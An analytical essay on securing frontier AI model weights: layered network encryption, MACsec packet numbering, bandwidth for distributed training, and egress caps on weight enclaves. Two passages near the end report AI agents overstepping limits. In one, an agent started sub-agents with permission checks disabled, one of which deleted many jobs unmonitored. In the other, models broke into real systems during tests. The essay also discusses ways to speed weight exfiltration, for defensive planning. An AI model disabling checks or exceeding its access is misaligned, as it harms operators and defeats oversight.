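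The companies' own early commitments were more general. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed six security measures for advanced AI, including stronger network isolation and chips that would decrypt model weights only inside the chip. Google DeepMind began using RAND's security levels in February 2025 to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not the most capable states. None of these announcements specified two layers of network encryption from different manufacturers.

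According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 and taking effect on January 1, 2027 requires large frontier developers to protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access. A company could cite NSA's published design as evidence that it had followed a demanding example, but could not claim NSA's approval.

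### Copying the design, seeking government equipment, or avoiding the network

A company can copy NSA's multi-site design without anyone's permission. With five facilities, it would need 20 encryptors and firewalls, two certificate authorities and some extra staff, a small expense for a business that builds data centers. The company should copy the whole design, because the parts that the draft omits are among the cheapest and do much to keep the layers independent.

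How much a second layer helps depends on the attacker. It does little against an attacker who can defeat almost any single product, which a state's top-priority operation may be able to do. But if a standard operation had only a 10 percent chance of defeating each layer (an invented figure), two independent layers would reduce its chance of success to 1 percent. On these assumptions, copying CSfC is an excellent defense at SL4 but a poor one at SL5, the level Thiergart and colleagues are writing for.

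This is the best reason to seek Type 1 equipment, which NSA examines much more closely. But the company would need a government sponsor or a new legal arrangement. It would also have to accept government keys and custody rules, which could keep many foreign researchers away from the equipment. And it would have to trust NSA, which is one of the world's most capable attackers and once promoted a random number generator that others turned into a back door. Putting a Type 1 device in series with a commercial encryptor would largely address this last concern, because neither NSA nor the commercial manufacturer could read the traffic through its own device alone.

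Some companies may prefer to trust neither kind of encryptor and keep their most valuable data off long-distance networks. They can do this with weights that stay in one building, but it is much harder with everything else, because researchers in other cities need to send code and read results, which also contain secrets. A company that wants remote offices on its protected network will therefore need encrypted links even if the weights never cross them.

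A company can begin with the commercial design and add government equipment later. It could install two commercial layers in months, while negotiating access to Type 1 devices could take years. The change would be easier if, from the start, the company built rooms that meet the government's custody rules and chose a layout that lets staff replace one encryptor without rebuilding the other layer.

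## Whether double encryption fits AI training and weight protection

An AI company could use two layers of encryption on three kinds of links: between an office and a training site, between two sites that train one model together, and between sites that transfer finished weights. Ordinary equipment is fast enough for the office link and for transferring weights. Joint training may need hundreds of encryptors or only four, depending on the training method. On all three links, the encryption protects data only between buildings, and a thief may find the computers inside easier to attack.

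### An office that reaches a training site

Researchers in San Francisco send code to a data center in Texas and read the results. This use is the closest to the one NSA designed its multi-site package for. If 500 people use an average of 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) each, the link carries 5 gigabits per second (Gb/s). One 10 Gb/s encryptor per layer at each end can handle that, so the link needs four in all. Light in fiber takes about 12 milliseconds to cover 2,500 kilometers, and hardware encryptors add far less than that, so nobody would notice the delay.

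The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires every place where people use the protected network to be a Red Zone, so a company that follows it could not extend this access to laptops at home and would have little use for NSA's mobile design. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes plans for a small mock-up of a similar setup, with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections.

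### How much traffic joint training creates

Training a model repeats one step, up to millions of times. The computers process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change (the gradients), and update the weights. In data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the sites combine their gradients before the next step. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next site. According to NVIDIA, these two methods suit links between data centers. Methods that split up the work more finely exchange data too often to work over links with that much delay.

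With data parallelism, each site sends about as much data per step as the model contains. If a model has N weights, each gradient takes b bits, and the sites allow t seconds for the exchange, the link needs a speed of

r = Nb / t.

For a model with a trillion weights, 16-bit gradients and 1.6 seconds, that is 10 terabits per second (Tb/s).

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a much larger case, a hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights trained at 23 sites in the eastern United States drawing a total of 10 gigawatts. Each step takes about five seconds, and the exchange is limited to a quarter of a second so that it lengthens the run by at most 5 percent. Each pair of neighboring sites then needs 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), or 6,000 Tb/s, in both directions. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI meant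 this as a stress test and expects much of the computing in a real project of that size to go to work that is easier to spread out.

Companies have already built smaller versions. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that directly connects the company's newest AI data centers so they can train models together. TechInformed reported that Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year and that OpenAI uses the network. Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive quoted in *multicluster training*, put the network's capacity at up to 400 Tb/s.

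### How many encryptors a fast link needs

Dedicated network encryptors, such as those from Thales and Senetas, reach about 100 Gb/s. A 10 Tb/s link therefore needs 100 of them per layer at each end, or 400 in total for two layers.

Network switches and routers can encrypt much faster, because their makers build MACsec into the ports. In 2025 Broadcom and Cisco announced chips for linking AI data centers. Each chip handles 51.2 Tb/s in total, on ports of up to 800 Gb/s, and encrypts at full speed. The table counts both layers and both ends.

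| Link | Traffic | 100 Gb/s encryptors | 800 Gb/s ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to training site (invented figure) | 5 Gb/s | 4 | 4 |
| Trillion-weight model, exchanged in 1.6 seconds | 10 Tb/s | 400 | 52 |
| Microsoft's network, if one link carried all of it | 400 Tb/s | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Epoch AI's modeled run, between two neighbors | 6 Pb/s | 240,000 | 30,000 |

If a 100 Gb/s encryptor costs $50,000 (an invented price), encryptors for the 10 Tb/s link would cost $20 million, which a company that spends billions on each data center can afford. At that price, encryptors for all 23 links in Epoch AI's example would cost about $276 billion. Epoch AI estimated $410 million for the whole network without encryption and about $150 billion for the servers, so only encryption built into the network equipment makes sense at that scale.

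Competing brands of router often use the same Broadcom chips. If the chip does the encrypting, one flaw in it could break both layers, so a company that wants independent layers would have to ask which chip is inside each product, much as NSA's buyers once had to ask about cryptographic libraries. The SL5 draft also sets a minimum of FIPS level 3 validation, and the makers of large routers have generally settled for less, which pushes a company back toward the slower dedicated boxes.

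Four hundred encryptors also need more patching than four and fail more often. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, all 400 work at once only 67 percent of the time. One failure removes only a hundredth of the link's capacity if the network spreads the remaining traffic over the other paths. But in ordinary data parallelism every site waits for the slowest exchange, so a single overloaded path can delay the entire run.

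### Why fast MACsec needs longer packet numbers

MACsec gives each frame a packet number, which does the same job as IPsec's sequence number. The packet number is also part of the initialization vector, which must never repeat under one key. When the numbers run out, the link must get a new key or stop.

The original MACsec standard used 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion frames per key. A full-size frame carries 1,500 bytes of data and takes up about 1,570 bytes of the line's time, including the MACsec fields and the gap between frames. At 100 Gb/s the encryptor sends

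100,000,000,000 / (1,570 × 8) ≈ 8 million frames per second,

and the numbers run out after about 540 seconds, or nine minutes. At 800 Gb/s they last 67 seconds. Small frames use them up faster still: the smallest Ethernet frames would exhaust a 100 Gb/s link's supply in about 40 seconds. Frames of 9,000 bytes stretch it to 52 minutes.

A device can change keys every few minutes, and it normally starts a change when three quarters of the numbers have been used. But each change requires messages between the two ends, and if they don't get through for a few minutes, the link goes down. With 100 parallel paths and two layers, staff would rely on more than a thousand successful key changes an hour.

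Extended packet numbering, which the standards body IEEE added in 2013, lengthens the packet number to 64 bits. At 100 Gb/s with full-size frames, the numbers last about 73,000 years. Frames stay the same length because the sender transmits only the lower 32 bits and the receiver works out the rest from the frames it has accepted. Both ends must support the extension. The operator should still change keys regularly, perhaps every few hours, so that a stolen key decrypts only a limited amount of traffic.

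### Training methods that send less

A company can also reduce the traffic by using training techniques that need much less bandwidth than plain data parallelism. Several groups have used such techniques to train models with billions of weights over ordinary internet connections. With plain data parallelism, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion weights) over those connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

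One of the best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. If the shared copy started at θ and site m has reached θₘ, the M sites calculate the average difference

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ)

and use it to update the shared copy, as if it were a gradient. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which also lowers the peak.

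*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central synchronizer collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and proceeds once a minimum number have sent theirs. The paper estimates that training a model with 5 billion weights at two data centers, with processors busy 95 percent of the time, requires 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. Google DeepMind (2026) also reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In its tests, models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones.

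The reduction is about 236-fold. If it held for the trillion-weight model, the 10 Tb/s link would shrink to about 42 Gb/s, and four 100 Gb/s encryptors could replace 400. This is very uncertain because the largest of these models is far smaller than a frontier model. The method also suits encryptors that block all traffic when they fail, because a site that loses its link can continue training and catch up later. An expired certificate would therefore no longer stop the whole run.

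The traffic is just as sensitive when there is less of it, because the synchronizer fetches fragments of the model itself. An eavesdropper who broke both layers of encryption for one full round of fragments would have the complete weights.

### Copying weights between sites

A finished model is a lot of data for a thief to take, but a modern network can move it quickly. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, which take 80 seconds to cross a 100 Gb/s link and about 13 minutes at 10 Gb/s, so two ordinary encryptors at each end are fast enough.

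That speed also helps an eavesdropper. Someone who records the link for those 80 seconds has an encrypted copy of the whole model, very likely under a single key in each layer, and can store it until someone breaks both layers. Weeks of recorded office traffic, by contrast, may contain little of value. But model weights probably lose their value much sooner than diplomatic secrets, because better models replace them, so the encryption may need to last only a few years.

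The company can add a third layer cheaply by encrypting the file before it enters the tunnels. In the SL5 draft, weights are encrypted at their origin and decrypted only by the AI chip that will use them. An attacker who took over the inner encryptor would see only encrypted weights. But the chips are not ready for this role. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks.

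### What the tunnels cannot stop

An encryptor encrypts whatever the site's computers are allowed to send, and it cannot distinguish a researcher's results from stolen weights disguised as results.

If a dishonest employee or malware on a server sends stolen weights through the tunnel to another company office, the encryption helps the thief by hiding the contents from any monitor along the route.

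Cloud computing adds the cloud provider's executives and staff to the insiders who could steal a model's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that senior executives at Amazon or Google could order staff to extract Claude's weights from machines in their own data centers, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access would succeed without much difficulty. The argument is not evidence that anyone has tried. If it is right, encrypting the lines between those data centers would not help, because the attackers would already have physical access to the servers.

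AI agents are a newer kind of insider. If a company gives an agent legitimate access to a training cluster, the agent's commands pass through every encryptor just as a researcher's do. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because no monitoring covered that agent. Staff discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone, so an agent that had copied files instead might have gone unnoticed.

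Isolation can also fail through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as a form of insider threat. It says many defenses against states should also work against such a model, but leaves specific measures to later versions.

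### Enclaves and a cap on outgoing data

The draft counters thieves who are already inside by making the weights slow to remove. All systems that need direct access to the weights, including those that train and run the model, sit in a weight enclave within a single facility. Only approved and signed software may run there. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how many bits can leave per second, regardless of sender or content.

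The time to remove S bytes at a rate of r bits per second is 8S/r.

| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 46 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 1.3 years |

Unlike a monitor, the cap does not have to recognize a theft, so it works on encrypted traffic. It also works if an attacker controls every computer in the enclave, as long as those computers cannot reprogram the hardware that enforces it. A thief who wants to stay hidden must also leave room for normal traffic. If they used a tenth of a 1 Mb/s cap, removing one terabyte would take about two and a half years.

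Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate, and choosing one is harder than the table suggests because an attacker can shorten the theft. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 usually damages a model only slightly, and it cuts the time needed to steal the model from 93 days to 23. If ten enclaves hold the same model, an attacker inside all of them could take a different tenth from each and steal the uncompressed terabyte in about nine days. The company should therefore set a total rate for the model and divide it among the enclaves.

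The cap also limits useful work. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and it requires other controls where that is not so. At roughly 32 bits per token (a word fragment), 1 Mb/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for around 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, but far too little for a service with millions of customers. In internal research, the company can keep more of the traffic inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. If nine tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the same limit supports about 6,000 agents. The company could also send out only high-level plans for experiments and have less capable models outside the enclave carry them out.

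The draft bans direct links between enclaves, so large transfers travel on encrypted physical media. This is a small inconvenience for copying a finished model, because a few drives hold all the weights. The company could protect the drives with two layers of encryption, as NSA's Data at Rest package does for laptops. A thief could still copy the drives and wait until the encryption can be broken, but would have to get close to a guarded courier, whereas someone tapping a cable can stay far from either site.

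### Whether long links can be secured at all

The ban reflects the draft's uncertainty about whether encryptors in series can keep out the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues ask readers for evidence and say it may change the requirements.

Adding encryptors helps little if the attacker is good enough. If the layers are fully independent and a state has a 90 percent chance of defeating each one, cutting its chance of success to 1 percent would take 44 layers. If its chance per layer is 10 percent, two layers are enough. The case for the ban therefore depends on how strong each product is against such a state, and there are no public figures for that.

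The ban makes distributed training difficult, because the sites must exchange far more data than the cap allows. Ordinary data parallelism sends data roughly equal to the model's size out of each site at every step. Even Google's 0.84 Gb/s, for a model with only 5 billion weights, is 840 times a limit of 1 Mb/s. A limit high enough for the sites to train together would also let a thief take data quickly, since a terabyte could leave in 2.6 hours at 0.84 Gb/s.

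Sites could synchronize by courier instead. A van carrying 100 drives of 30 terabytes each on a one-day trip moves an average of about 280 Gb/s, which is enough capacity, but the delay is a problem. At five seconds a step, each site would take about 17,000 training steps between exchanges, while the original DiLoCo experiments mostly used about 500. Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model can learn well with such long gaps. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by physical media as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This use is more promising because sites can generate those attempts separately, but they would be working with weights up to a day old.

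Another reply is that companies can do without distant sites for now. Epoch AI expects them to prefer large single campuses and to spread a training run over several regions only when they cannot get enough power in one place. One campus under construction in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts. In the meantime, a company under the ban has to find all the power for a run in one place, and may wait years for it. The largest spare capacity that Epoch AI found at any one gas plant was about 800 megawatts, and applications to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid were taking over 55 months.

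What counts as one facility also matters. If a campus of several buildings counts as one, a company could still split a training run as Google did with Gemini 2.5, using short cables in guarded conduit to connect the buildings. The draft does not yet specify whether an enclave should be isolated at the level of the rack, the room or the building.

Banning the link may also protect the part of the system that is already strongest, because most state attackers would probably target the servers or the staff long before they tried to break two encryptors. But tapping a cable is harder to notice than recruiting an employee, and recording the traffic leaves nothing for the company to discover. An adversary with a billion dollars can try both. If a company connects two enclaves for training, it should accept that the cap no longer protects the weights on that route, and that their protection there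 depends entirely on the encryptors and the security of both ends.

### What AI companies have published about outgoing traffic

Anthropic has published the most detail about its bandwidth limits, but has never said what rate they allow. It introduced the limits in May 2025 and called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. Setting them had already forced it to find out what data was leaving and why. It expected to eventually make the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed, and thought it might one day have to move the weights to isolated networks.

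By February 2026 Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. The SL5 draft makes a stronger claim for its cap, which should hold even if nobody detects anything. Anthropic's protections still did not cover the most capable states, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The report still lists the limits among ten main controls, according to rud.is, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

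OpenAI instead blocks outgoing connections unless someone has approved them in advance, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report. This restricts where data can go, but a thief who takes over an approved destination can get around it. A bandwidth limit would still restrict how much data the thief could take, so a careful company would use both.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future." The prototypes did not focus on comparable physical security. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic and had built a tool that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. It wants the tool mainly to detect tampering with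 its models, but such a check could also expose a thief who disguises stolen weights as a model's answers, which neither an encryptor nor a bandwidth limit can do.
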